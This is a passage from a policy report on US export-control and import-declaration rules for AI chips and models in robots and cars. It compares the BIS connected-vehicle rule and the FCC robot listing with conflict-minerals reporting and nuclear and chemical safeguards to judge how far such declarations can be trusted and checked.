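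Lichtenbaum considers the legal basis for this reading unclear, because the supplier of a part is arguably not using or servicing the chip. That objection is persuasive for the camera, which would work with any processor, but weaker for software written to run on the chip.

BIS tells companies to ask their supplier whether the necessary licences exist. A server company that buys directly from Huawei can ask someone who should know. The buyer of a finished robot would have to ask the robot maker, which might have bought the computer from a module company that bought the chip from a distributor. BIS makes an exception for companies that obtain a chip only to test what it can do.

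### An unlisted robot maker with a listed firm's processor

Suppose a Vietnamese company builds inspection robots around Huawei's Ascend 310 chip, and an American firm wants to sell it laser sensors. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, but the robot maker is not on the list and no listed company owns it. The sale is therefore lawful if the sensors need no licence for Vietnam. The American firm may also buy the finished robots if import rules allow it and the firm has no reason to think that making the chip broke US law.

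Screening would flag neither transaction. It would flag the sensor sale if the sensors went to Huawei for assembly, because Huawei would then be a party to the sale. To assess the rest, the American firm would need the exact chip model, its performance, the factory that made it and any licences for its production. It might get the model and performance from the robot maker's parts list, but the robot maker may not know which factory made the chip or what licences covered its production.

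If the chip's maker were under full blocking sanctions instead, the American firm could not buy from it directly. A chip the maker had already sold outright would normally no longer be its property. But a continuing royalty or paid update service might leave the blocked company with an interest in the robot, which would be a reason to get legal advice before buying it.

### A cleaning robot with a listed developer's open model

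BIS put Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM family of AI models, on the Entity List in January 2025. Suppose a Texas company downloads one of Zhipu's smaller open models so that its cleaning robots can understand spoken instructions, then exports the robots to Canada. The company has sent Zhipu nothing, so the download is not an export to a listed party. If Zhipu has made the weights freely available, they are outside US export regulations, and General Prohibition 10 does not apply to them. This seems to hold even if Zhipu trained the model on smuggled chips, though the prohibition would still apply to the chips.

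The Texas company could need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished source code or technical data for a joint improvement of the model, because that would be an export to a listed company. Treasury sanctions would be stricter. If Zhipu were a blocked company that kept the copyright and licensed the weights, it would arguably have an interest in each copy. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported that BIS has warned it may list foreign companies for training models that could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even without an export violation. Such a listing would restrict exports to the developer, but the Texas company could keep using a model it had already downloaded.

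The screening software would compare the Texas company's Canadian customer with the lists and find no match. It would have no information about which earlier model the company's AI model was built from, and the model's name would not show this if the company had fine-tuned and renamed it.

### A lawful buyer who resells to a listed company

Suppose the Singapore distributor in the earlier example sells two of its ten Ohio robots to Xinghe. American goods remain subject to US export law wherever they are, so the distributor needs a licence if Xinghe's entry covers them. It usually makes no difference that the robots are ordinary and needed no licence for Singapore. The entry would also apply if Xinghe took delivery at a Singapore warehouse that the list doesn't mention, because a listing applies to the company and not just its published address.

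The Ohio company also broke the law if it knew of the planned resale when it shipped the robots, but it probably didn't if it had no such knowledge and there were no warning signs. Its screening correctly found no match for the distributor, which was not on any list. Only a search for the second buyer's name would have produced an alert, and the distributor was the one in a position to run that search.

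The Ohio company could have asked the distributor for its customers' names, or for a written promise not to resell to listed parties. According to Akin Gump, BIS treats a customer's unwillingness to answer such requests as a possible red flag in its advice on AI chips. It would be sensible to do the same with robots, but a distributor that buys for stock may not yet know who its customers will be.

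To trace the two robots, an agency would need the second buyer's name, the date of the resale and the serial numbers. The distributor has this information, and the Ohio company might get some of it if Xinghe registers the robots for updates. Once the company knows of an unlawful resale, however, General Prohibition 10 forbids it to service those two robots without permission from BIS, and on the bureau's broad reading a software update would count as service.

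## What companies must declare about the contents of a machine

Screening software works from names, so an agency can learn about the chip or model inside a machine only if someone supplies that information. Two American import regimes already require companies to supply some of it. One covers cars, and the other has covered mobile robots since July 2026. Neither serves export control, but they are the closest thing the United States has to a declaration of what is inside a machine that runs AI.

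### Declarations, applications and inspections

A company that files a declaration informs an authority and then goes ahead with its transaction, whereas a company that applies for a licence has to wait for permission. Either document may include a certification, in which a named person vouches that the contents are true. An inspection report requires someone to examine the machine or the company's records, ideally someone the company doesn't pay.

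Under the connected-car rule, which BIS finalised in January 2025, a company that files a declaration can proceed without waiting for a response from BIS, according to Abbatiello, Gevarter and Zeng's *Connected Vehicles Final Rule*. A company that wants to do something the rule prohibits must apply for a "specific authorization" and wait, normally for up to 90 days. BIS can attach conditions to the authorization, such as outside audits and access for inspectors. A company that only files a declaration may hire an outside assessor, but the assessor's report goes to the company, not to BIS.

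### The connected-car declaration

The rule bans certain Chinese and Russian technology from new passenger cars for the US market. It covers the hardware and software that let a car communicate by radio, and the software of automated driving systems. These systems can do all of the driving for a sustained period, at least under some conditions, so driver-assistance software that needs a human to do part of the driving does not count as one.

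An American carmaker's laboratory in Shanghai counts as Chinese for this purpose because Chinese law applies to it. Employing a Chinese engineer in Ohio does not make the carmaker's software Chinese, although under the deemed-export rule that engineer's nationality could decide whether the company needs a licence.

Companies must file a declaration when a transaction is lawful but involves a "foreign interest", for example if a German supplier licenses its software to an American carmaker. The rule applies to US companies that make or import cars for the US market, add driving software to them, or import connectivity hardware. A car needs no declaration if its software is purely American or if the only foreign interest is a shareholding that gives no control. BIS refused to exempt suppliers from allied countries because a German supplier may buy from a Chinese one.

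The filer must submit the declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. If nothing important has changed a year later, the filer can confirm the old declaration, and a software update alone does not require a new one. According to a compliance guide from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the software ban starts with model year 2027. Hardware importers have until model year 2030, or until 1 January 2029 for parts with no model year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 1* (2026) exempts some imports of complete cars from the declaration.

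The table lists the contents required by the Code of Federal Regulations' *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025). The FCC ID in the second row is the code of a radio device that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has authorised.

| Subject | Declaration for software | Declaration for connectivity hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Filer | Name, address and contact person | Same |
| Product | Make, model, trim and series of vehicle identification numbers | FCC ID, if known; make and model of the car, if known |
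| Origin | Certification that no Chinese or Russian party designed, developed, made or supplied the software | Same, for the hardware |
| Research | Certification that the company has investigated its supply chain and that it or a third party keeps the evidence | Same |
| Minimum content of the evidence | Author, timestamp, component name and supplier for all proprietary additions | None specified |
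| Holder of the evidence | Name of whoever keeps it | Same |
| Suppliers | Certification that the company has taken "all possible measures" to ensure that BIS can get suppliers' documents on request | Same |
| Earlier filings | Whether this is an update, and the date of the last submission | Same |

The electronic form adds little to this. On the Bureau of Industry and Security's sample screens, the company names the software and describes it in a text box. The sample name is "SDK", short for software development kit, which could be almost anything. The company makes its certifications with yes-or-no buttons. Hardware importers who don't know which car a part will go into can select "Unknown Vehicle", according to the bureau's guide to its filing portal, *Compliance Application and Reporting System (CARS) Connected Vehicles Rule* (2026).

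Suppose an American company imports a German electric car that drives itself on motorways. A French supplier trained the neural network that does the driving, and the network runs on an Nvidia processor. The declaration would give the car's make, model, trim and identification numbers, and perhaps a line such as "automated driving software, version 4". The company would not have to name the French supplier, the network or the processor. BIS would have the company's assurance that the software is not Chinese or Russian, and would know whom to ask for the details left out.

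A senior officer, or an employee with authority to sign, certifies that the information is "accurate and complete in all material respects" to the best of their knowledge. Anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a false statement to the federal government commits a crime under section 1001 of the US criminal code. Wilfully violating the car rule can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. A company that makes an honest mistake has 60 days after discovering it to correct anything that could mislead BIS about the true source of the product.

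The word "complete" refers only to the information in the declaration, which has no field for the processor that runs the driving software. The importer of the German car could therefore leave out the Nvidia chip and still file a complete declaration.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand more information at any time, including reports under oath, and companies must keep their records for ten years. In its early guidance on the form, BIS told companies that it would follow up only if it needed more information.

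### Why the parts lists stay with the company

BIS originally planned to collect much more. Its 2024 proposal would have required companies to attach hardware and software bills of materials to each declaration and to list the outside servers that a car's hardware connects to, with the country of each server.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) summarises the industry's objections in its explanation of the final rule. Companies argued that automated scanning tools might not produce the level of detail BIS wanted, and that they could not gather all the information in time for model year 2027. Parts suppliers did not want to give carmakers a full list because they thought this would reveal trade secrets to a customer. Some preferred to send the list directly to BIS. Others feared that hackers would target a government archive of car designs.

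BIS gave way on nearly all of this. Companies or their suppliers now keep the lists, in any format, and show them to BIS on request. BIS also removed each component's version, hash and unique identifier from the minimum records. A company's full file might therefore identify a model only as "perception network", with an author, a date and a supplier. BIS could start an inquiry from that entry, but couldn't use it to establish which model is in the car.

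One commenter wanted BIS to collect the software lists, compare the suppliers' names with those of companies under foreign control, and check the hashes against the published source of each component. BIS replied that it would not act on these suggestions because it no longer required the lists.

BIS also rejected the opposite request, to let companies keep records and file nothing. It argued that companies that have to sign a certification will investigate their suppliers before a banned part gets into cars, whereas with records alone the part would often be discovered only afterwards, when the remedy is a recall. This is a good argument that declarations change what carmakers buy, but it is less convincing as an argument that they inform the government, because the results of the investigation stay in the company's files. BIS estimates that filling in the form takes about 4 hours, while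 each submission takes 75 to 150 hours once the investigation and record-keeping are included.

BIS still expects the declarations to spare it a "needle-in-a-haystack" search. That seems partly right, because it will know which companies sell cars with foreign software and who holds the supporting documents, which is more than it knows about most robot exporters.

### What the definitions leave out

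The rule's most important omission for AI chips is the driving computer. BIS regulates the driving software but not the hardware it runs on, because this hardware varies a lot between carmakers and rarely has its own external connection. Declarations therefore don't cover a processor that an export officer would check against the 3A090 thresholds, unless the same chip also handles the car's radio communications. The rule also excludes cameras, laser sensors and cloud servers.

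Firmware is software that a developer writes for one hardware device to control it. BIS excluded it because it usually comes with the device, so a ban on Chinese firmware would have amounted to a ban on Chinese hardware. In doubtful cases, whether software is covered depends largely on which processor runs it. A neural network that detects pedestrians on the car's central processor can be covered software, while a small one on the camera's own controller probably isn't.

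Code from before 17 March 2026 is also exempt, as long as no company under a foreign adversary's control has maintained or changed it since. Tracing who wrote every part of an old code base would have been a heavy burden, and BIS wanted to give companies a year to move the work elsewhere. If a Chinese firm finished a lane-detection network in February 2026 and sold it to an American carmaker, which has maintained it ever since, the carmaker can use it without declaring it. The exemption would not apply if the Chinese firm had retrained the network in April.

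BIS treats software that remains covered much more strictly than exports. A single Chinese component makes the whole driving suite count as Chinese, whereas the *de minimis* rule for exports usually has a 25 percent threshold. BIS rejected a similar threshold for cars because a company could pad its software with extra code to make the Chinese share look small.

### Whether an open-weight model counts as open-source software

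The rule also exempts open-source software, which it defines as software whose human-readable source code is available "in its entirety" for anyone to use, study, change and pass on. An open-weight model fits this definition poorly. A person can learn almost nothing about how the model works by reading its weights, and many developers who publish weights don't release their training data.

BIS evidently had such models in mind when it added the words "in its entirety". It did so partly because of how AI developers use the term "open source", and it explained that neural networks do not qualify if their developers fail to share the source code or training data in full. Most open-weight models therefore fall outside the exemption. A company might point out that only the explanation mentions training data, while the regulation itself refers to source code, but it would be risky to import several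 thousand cars on that basis.

American export law exempts published model weights, but the same weights may be banned technology if a Chinese company made the model and it helps to drive an imported car.

An older Chinese model could still be allowed under the exemption for code from before March 2026. If Alibaba released a model in 2025 and has not changed that version since, the exemption seems to cover it, whether or not the model counts as open source.

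A fully open model can also lose its exemption if a company modifies it for proprietary purposes and doesn't share the result. That seems to cover a carmaker that fine-tunes a model on its own driving data. But BIS says elsewhere in its explanation that customisation within the terms of an open-source licence doesn't count as such a modification, and many of these licences permit private changes. The two statements are hard to reconcile. A carmaker could ask BIS for an advisory opinion, which should take about 60 days.

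### The supplier registry and the number of filings

Suppliers often know far more about a component than the carmaker does, but at first only carmakers and hardware importers could apply for an authorization. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026), issued on 18 June, created an Approved Supplier Registry that lets suppliers apply directly for products that would otherwise be banned. If the bureau finds no unacceptable risk, it lists the supplier and the product together. Carmakers may then use that product without their own authorization, but they must include it in their declarations.

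The registry application requires much more information than a declaration. The supplier must describe its ownership, product, internal controls and security standards, according to the form's outline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Connected Vehicles Submission* (2026). It must also name the carmakers it supplies or plans to supply or, if it doesn't know them, its immediate customers. BIS may therefore know a great deal about a component with an admitted Chinese link and almost nothing about one that a carmaker has certified as having no such link. BIS publishes only the supplier's name and a short description of the product.

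The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates in its *Supporting Statement A* (2026) that 25 to 50 suppliers may apply. It expects around 430 submissions a year under the car rule, including declarations, applications for authorization and requests for advice, and allows 20 hours of staff time for each. That makes 8,600 hours a year, or the work of four or five full-time officials. Nobody could spend that long on each of the millions of export records. These figures are planning estimates, not counts of actual filings, and BIS has no plans to publish detailed statistics.

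### The listing of foreign-made robots

The FCC regulates devices that use radio, including nearly every mobile robot. It also keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers a security risk. As Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) explains, equipment on the list cannot receive a new FCC authorization, which a company generally needs to import or sell a radio device in the United States.

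On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, after a group of government agencies found that they threaten national security. According to the FCC's fact sheet (2026), the listing applies to all foreign countries, so a new German robot is treated the same as a new Chinese one. Robot models that already have an authorization can stay on the market.

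Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* summarises an advanced robotic device as a mobile, networked robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), has sensors and can navigate at least partly by itself. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC adds foreign-produced power inverters and advanced robotic devices* gives the full definition, which also considers the robot's distance from its operator. Humanoids, robot dogs and wheeled warehouse robots can all meet this definition, but an industrial arm bolted to the floor can't because it isn't mobile.

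The definition is unusual in naming model weights. According to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, it covers software "running either locally or remotely", including firmware and weights, that controls functions such as navigation, data collection or remote command. A robot that gets its driving commands from a server can therefore fall under the definition, as can one that carries its own model. BIS, by contrast, left firmware out of the car rule.

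But this clause only helps determine whether a machine is an advanced robot. It does not require the maker to tell the FCC which weights the robot uses, who trained them or where the server is.

The listing excludes drones, which have their own entry, and connected vehicles of any weight. The car rule covers vehicles only up to 10,000 pounds, so neither it nor the listing seems to cover a heavier driverless lorry. BIS said in 2025 that it would write a separate rule for heavier vehicles. BIS does not regard a pavement delivery robot as a connected vehicle, so the robot can count as an advanced robot under the listing.

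### Counting the cost of the parts

A robot assembled in the United States can still count as "foreign-produced". LexBlog (2026) traces the definition to the Buy American rules for federal purchasing, under which a product is domestic only if it is manufactured in the United States with enough American content. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes the threshold as more than 65 percent of the device's total value, rising in 2029. However, the Buy American test compares the cost of domestic components with the cost of all components.

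An applicant for FCC authorization has to certify that its device is not on the Covered List. For a robot maker, that certification now depends on a calculation. For example, the parts of an Ohio warehouse robot might cost $20,000, including a $2,500 AI module from Taiwan and $4,000 of Chinese motors and batteries.

| | Original module | Stronger module |
|---|---|---|
| AI module from Taiwan | $2,500 | $3,500 |
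| Chinese motors and batteries | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| American parts | $13,500 | $13,500 |
| American share of component cost | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| Status | Domestic | Foreign-produced |

A more expensive chip would thus put an otherwise unchanged robot on the list. From the certification itself, the FCC would learn only whether the robot is on the list, and nothing about the chip.

The calculation is even less informative about models. A Chinese open-weight model is free to download, so using one doesn't change the American share. The Texas cleaning robot with Zhipu's model, from the discussion of screening, could still count as a domestic product.

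The FCC may start examining components more closely. Steptoe's *The FCC's Covered List* describes a proposal to refuse authorization to devices that contain "logic-bearing hardware components" from a company whose own devices the FCC must refuse. Robot makers would then need to know who made their processors.

### The file for a conditional approval

The maker of a foreign-produced robot can ask for a conditional approval, which exempts a device or class of devices from the FCC's Covered List. Only the Department of War (the Pentagon) can grant one for robots. Applicants must disclose their ownership and provide a detailed bill of materials, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) says that they must also disclose information about software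 and firmware. Applicants should expect further questions from officials, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*.

An official could learn from such a file which processor a robot contains and who supplied it. The official might also learn which AI model it uses, depending on how much software detail the agency requires. But only companies that want to sell a new foreign-produced robot in the United States have a reason to compile one. The Ohio company with the cheaper module does not, and neither does a Chinese company that has given up on the American market.

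K&L Gates interprets the process as aimed more at moving production to the United States than at auditing security. If so, officials may study the bill of materials mainly to see which parts could come from American factories, though they would still have the list.

### What each authority learns

| Filing | Chip | Model | Maker | Location | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car declaration, software | Nothing | A description of the software in the company's own words | Filer and make of car, but not the software supplier | Nothing about individual cars | BIS |
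| Car declaration, hardware | Name of the communications part; FCC ID if known | Nothing | Importer, but not necessarily the part's maker | Nothing about individual parts | BIS |
| Car authorization or registry application | Description of communications hardware with a Chinese or Russian link | Description of software with such a link | Companies involved and their owners | Company addresses | BIS |
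| Robot certification | Nothing | Nothing | Applicant | Nothing | FCC |
| Robot approval file | Bill of materials | Software and firmware details | Owners and suppliers | Place of manufacture | Department of War |
| Export record | At most, a marker for advanced chips | Nothing | US seller | Destination on the day of export | Census Bureau, customs and BIS |

The European Union has an arrangement similar to the American one for cars. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires makers of connected products, including robots, to draw up a software bill of materials covering at least the top-level components. Under the act as adopted, this duty applies from December 2027. Makers keep the list in their technical file, and market-surveillance authorities can request it. Makers also sign an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product complies with the law but does not list its parts.

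### Using import data for export control

The office that receives the car declarations is part of BIS, which also licenses exports. The car rule's confidentiality provisions restrict release to the public, but they do not forbid export officers in the same bureau from reading a declaration. An export officer can therefore probably use one, at least in a national-security case. But BIS does not describe any routine sharing of declarations with export officers. It tells companies that the import office will use the filings to run its compliance programme, and federal employees who disclose confidential business information can face prosecution. An export officer would have to know that a useful file existed and then ask for it.

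The robot approval files are harder to get because another department decides on them. The FCC's ordinary authorization files are much easier to get because the commission publishes a large part of each one, often with photographs of the circuit boards. An officer with a robot's FCC ID may be able to read the processor's name in a photograph. This might well be the quickest way to identify the chip in a model sold both at home and abroad.

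Even with full access, an export officer would find that many of the filings cover machines that are not being exported. The car rule applies to vehicles for sale in the United States, and BIS confirmed that a factory which builds cars only for sale abroad does not count as a manufacturer under it. The filings also deal mostly with origin, such as whether a Chinese company wrote a car's software, while an export officer may need to know how powerful the car's processor is or who will receive the car.

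No general US export rule requires a comparable declaration for a finished robot, drone or car. An exporter describes the product when applying for a licence, but if the machine needs no licence, the exporter files an export record at most. For cars, BIS could close part of this gap fairly easily, because many carmakers already have to keep the names of software components and suppliers for their American sales. An export version would need more fields, especially for the exact processor, the number of processors and the version of the model. Carmakers that successfully opposed a parts list for American sales would no doubt object again. They would have a stronger case this time, because the government has little reason to care about the chips in a family car exported to Canada.

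## Whether a declaration can be trusted and checked

Suppose BIS did require exporters to declare the chips and models inside their robots. Officials would have a reliable picture of the machines leaving the country if five things were true:

1. The company knows what is in its machine.
2. The company declares it truthfully.
3. BIS can check what the company has declared.
4. BIS would notice if the company left something out.
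5. BIS acts while it can still make a difference.

The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and the claims are surely not independent, because a company that lies about a processor will also try to keep an inspector away from it. Defenders of declarations can reply that even an unreliable filing can be useful, since it makes a named person legally responsible and gives investigators a place to start. That reply answers some objections better than others.

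### What companies know about their own machines

A US reporting rule for four metals is a good test of whether companies can trace what they buy. Since 2014, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and need tantalum, tin, tungsten or gold for their products have had to file an annual report on where the metal came from. The rule concerns the Democratic Republic of the Congo and its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. A company first asks its suppliers about the country of origin. If the answers suggest that the metal came from the region, and it isn't scrap, the company must investigate further.

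GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), its final report on the rule, examined a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 reports that companies filed in 2023. Of the companies that investigated further, an estimated 62 percent could not determine whether their metals came from the region, with a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. Another 33 percent concluded that the metals may have come from there, and none could rule it out. Companies continue to file these reports, although Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) notes that they still have relief from enforcement of some due-diligence provisions.

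Most companies rely on surveys of their suppliers, and a single company may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers. About 42 percent of the companies that ran a survey reported that some suppliers had not answered, and 43 percent of all companies complained of incomplete or inaccurate answers. Some distributors refused to take part because they had not made the product. Other suppliers answered for everything they sell, so the customer could not tell which answers applied to the parts it had bought.

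A robot maker can identify its main processor much more easily than a company can trace the minerals in its products. Smelters melt ores from many mines together, which destroys the evidence of origin, but a processor keeps its markings. It is also one of the more expensive parts of the robot, and the robot maker's engineers write software for it, so they almost certainly know which one they bought. Facts further up the supply chain are more like the origin of minerals. To learn which factory made a Huawei chip, or which earlier model a supplier used to train a navigation network, a robot maker depends on what its suppliers know and are willing to tell it.

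Companies do seem to have learned something from the rule. The share that reached at least a preliminary conclusion about origin after asking their suppliers rose from 49 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2023. This supports BIS's argument that car makers will investigate their suppliers if they have to sign a certification, although progress was slow for a duty that had been in place for nearly a decade.

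Software lists have errors of a different kind, because companies usually generate them automatically. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular tools on 7,876 open-source projects. The tools read the files where programmers record the packages a program needs. Their lists disagreed, and all four tools left out components. The comparison shows that some lists are wrong, but it doesn't provide a single error rate for robots.

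If anything, the result is probably too favourable for AI models. Programmers normally record a package in a standard file, which a tool can find. A robot's model weights may be in a separate data file that the program loads when it starts, so a tool that looks only for packages would miss them. The robot maker's engineers would know about the model and could add it by hand, but an importer who received only the supplier's automatically generated list might not know anything was missing.

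### Why a company would tell the truth

Anyone who signs a false declaration risks prosecution, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently made that threat more credible. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year, and civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in calendar year 2024 to about $324 million in 2025.

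These totals are a weaker measure of false declarations than they appear, because the large cases are mostly about who received the goods. One settlement, with the chip-design company Cadence, accounted for $95 million of the roughly $108 million in administrative penalties, and it concerned sales to parties on the Entity List. In the data-centre chip cases, prosecutors have alleged that sellers hid the destination of their servers.

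The bureau's list of convictions includes a defendant who submitted false export filings as part of a scheme to smuggle stolen vehicles. The court imposed six months of home confinement, two years of probation and a $4,000 fine. Enforcement is relatively easy for used vehicles because officials can compare the identification numbers in export records with reports of stolen cars. A false statement about a robot's processor would be harder to discover because there is no comparable list.

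Legal liability should work well on a large manufacturer with American executives, a reputation and regular dealings with BIS, but it works less well on the companies that supply Russia, because a company that exists for one delivery has little to lose from a penalty years later. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips* summarises an investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle, which used customs data to trace Nvidia products that had reached Russia since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. More than 300 companies had supplied them, from countries including China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, and most had made only one delivery.

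Some of these companies may not have needed to lie. One of the two Finnish intermediaries in the investigation appears in the documents as a logistics company for a shipment from Türkiye. Its owner maintains that it broke no sanctions and that EU customs authorities cleared all its shipments. Even if the owner is right, clearance would show only that officials found no reason to stop the goods. The head of the other intermediary faces charges of violating sanctions.

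Yle found the trade through customs data, which evidently contained enough detail about the goods for journalists to connect them with Nvidia years later. Declarations can therefore expose a whole network even if officials accepted each shipment at the time. But the published €100 million figure covers many kinds of product and does not separate robot modules from graphics cards or server chips.

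A company's declaration can also be honest but uninformative. People who sign the car declaration certify it to the best of their knowledge, and a conflict-minerals filer may lawfully report that it could not determine the origin of its minerals. Liability for false statements gives a company no reason to look for information it would then have to declare. In a 2024 staff report quoted in Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*, the US Senate's investigations subcommittee found a similar problem among chipmakers, describing some as "conducting cursory checks on their customers" and avoiding responsibility for what their distributors did.

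Genuine documents can also accompany the wrong goods. United Nations investigators found that smugglers in eastern Congo had used papers from official tracing schemes to pass off illegal ore as legal. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used scheme had let workers tag minerals from unapproved mines, some controlled by armed groups, as if they came from approved ones. A dishonest reseller could similarly send a powerful processor module with the data sheet for a weak one.

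### How much BIS can check

In an end-use check, a BIS officer visits the foreign buyer to see whether it still has the goods and uses them as intended. BIS then rates the check favourable, unfavourable or unverified. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for instance because the company refused to cooperate or was not at its address. Staff can also select shipments that needed no licence, so an officer could in principle check the ten Ohio robots in Singapore.

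In fiscal year 2025 the bureau completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries, up from over 1,400 in 60 countries the year before. Officers stationed at embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of them. According to a bill on Congress.wiki, there were 11 of these officers as of 2025. That is about 147 checks per officer, or nearly three a week, and each officer's region often includes several countries.

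Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before shipment. The Census Bureau expects 16.8 million export filings in a year, so the other 1,786 checks amount to about one for every 9,400 filings. BIS targets its checks, but even if a bad shipment were a hundred times more likely than an average one to get a visit, about 99 out of 100 bad shipments would not get one.

No count of American robot exports by type of processor exists to compare with these figures. For scale, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. If BIS had used every check in 2025 to inspect robots and found ten at each address, its officers would have seen 18,400, or about 3 percent of that number. This comparison understates the share of exports BIS could check because most of those robots were not American exports, but it also overstates the share by leaving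 out drones and cars.

BIS objects to comparisons of this kind. In its reply to *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), a Commerce Department Office of Inspector General report on the Russia and Belarus controls, the bureau pointed out that it has no jurisdiction over the vast majority of American exports and that many others, such as farm goods, pose little risk. It also argued that the checks work, because almost 20 percent of those looking for diversion to Russia and Belarus did not have a favourable result.

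Of 676 checks in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, about 20 percent in total. BIS counts both groups as successes, but in the 94 unverified cases its officers could not find out what had happened to the goods. An unverified result is still a useful warning about a buyer. Because staff picked these shipments for their risk, the share of unfavourable and unverified results among ordinary shipments could be much lower.

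The inspector general also found that staff chose their targets by searching millions of shipping records by hand and tracking them in spreadsheets. One specialist looked at transactions from the past 12 months, another went back up to five years, and most did not say whether they used the bureau's targeting guide. The software could not combine data from several sources or alert staff to red flags. Adding a processor field to the export record would therefore help only if BIS also had a system that could search it and compare it with other records.

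Evidence from completed checks was often hard to find. The case system lacked shipping documents or other supporting records for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed. Staff later supplied documents for 79 of those, but could find none for seven, not even the officer's trip report.

A second audit covered China and Hong Kong, which received 1,786,369 American exports in fiscal year 2024. BIS selected 174 of them, or about one in 10,000, for a check after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined all 642 such checks from five years and found 99 still open in the system. Officers had never carried out 23 of those 99, and BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors. The goods in those 23 cases were worth about $1.75 million.

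More staff would help. BIS had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, up from 403 in 2013, but GAO found that it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs. Congress has since provided money to hire more officers abroad, and BIS reports a large increase in enforcement staff in 2026. BIS rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would make officers rush. That seems a weak reason, because BIS could estimate how many checks it needs without setting each officer a quota.

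Even in a well-run check, an officer learns more about a robot's location than about its contents. The officer can easily count ten robots in a warehouse, but to confirm the processor, they would have to open a robot or get its software to report the hardware. To identify the AI model, they would need access to the weights. Staff may ask the exporter for a brochure, technical specifications and photographs before the visit, but the inspector general found that they don't have to obtain any of these. A declaration that named the processor and gave serial numbers would give the officer something specific to look for.

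### What a company can leave out

Inspectors of nuclear material distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything is true, and a complete one, which contains everything it should. Suppose the Ohio company declares one AI module in each robot, with the right name and performance, but doesn't mention a second computer that runs the cameras. An officer who checked the declared module would find it as described and might accept the incomplete declaration.

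The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tests the correctness of nuclear declarations partly through bookkeeping. For each facility, it calculates the material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors measure 548, they have to decide whether 2 kilograms are missing or their instruments are slightly off. They can also analyse samples. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but samples of material it had shown inspectors indicated that it had done so more than once.

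This method works only for material that a country has declared. Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities and found the accounts in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium with large electromagnetic machines. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered the programme with help from a defector. That June, they photographed trucks carrying the machines away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

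The IAEA's members responded with the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which more than 140 countries have since brought into force. A country that accepts it must also declare things that contain no nuclear material, such as uranium mines, certain research and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles. They can also compare the declaration with satellite images and trade data. The IAEA no longer has to assume that a country's list of its facilities is complete.

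BIS has its own experience with such a system. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, American companies report to the bureau if they make, process, consume or trade certain chemicals above set amounts. For example, a plant must file a declaration if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. The information goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and BIS officials accompany its inspectors when they visit American plants.

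The exporting and importing countries both report transfers of the chemicals on the convention's control lists, so the OPCW can compare the two figures. They often don't match, usually because companies or governments count differently. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

Even these powers did not guarantee a complete declaration. Syria joined the convention in 2013, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and their ingredients, and gave them up for destruction. In April 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. By then, inspectors had spent years asking about gaps in Syria's declaration.

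| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical declarations | US declarations about machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity to balance | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Tonnes of listed chemicals | None |
| Second report for comparison | Reports from supplier and recipient countries | Reports from exporting and importing countries | Usually none |
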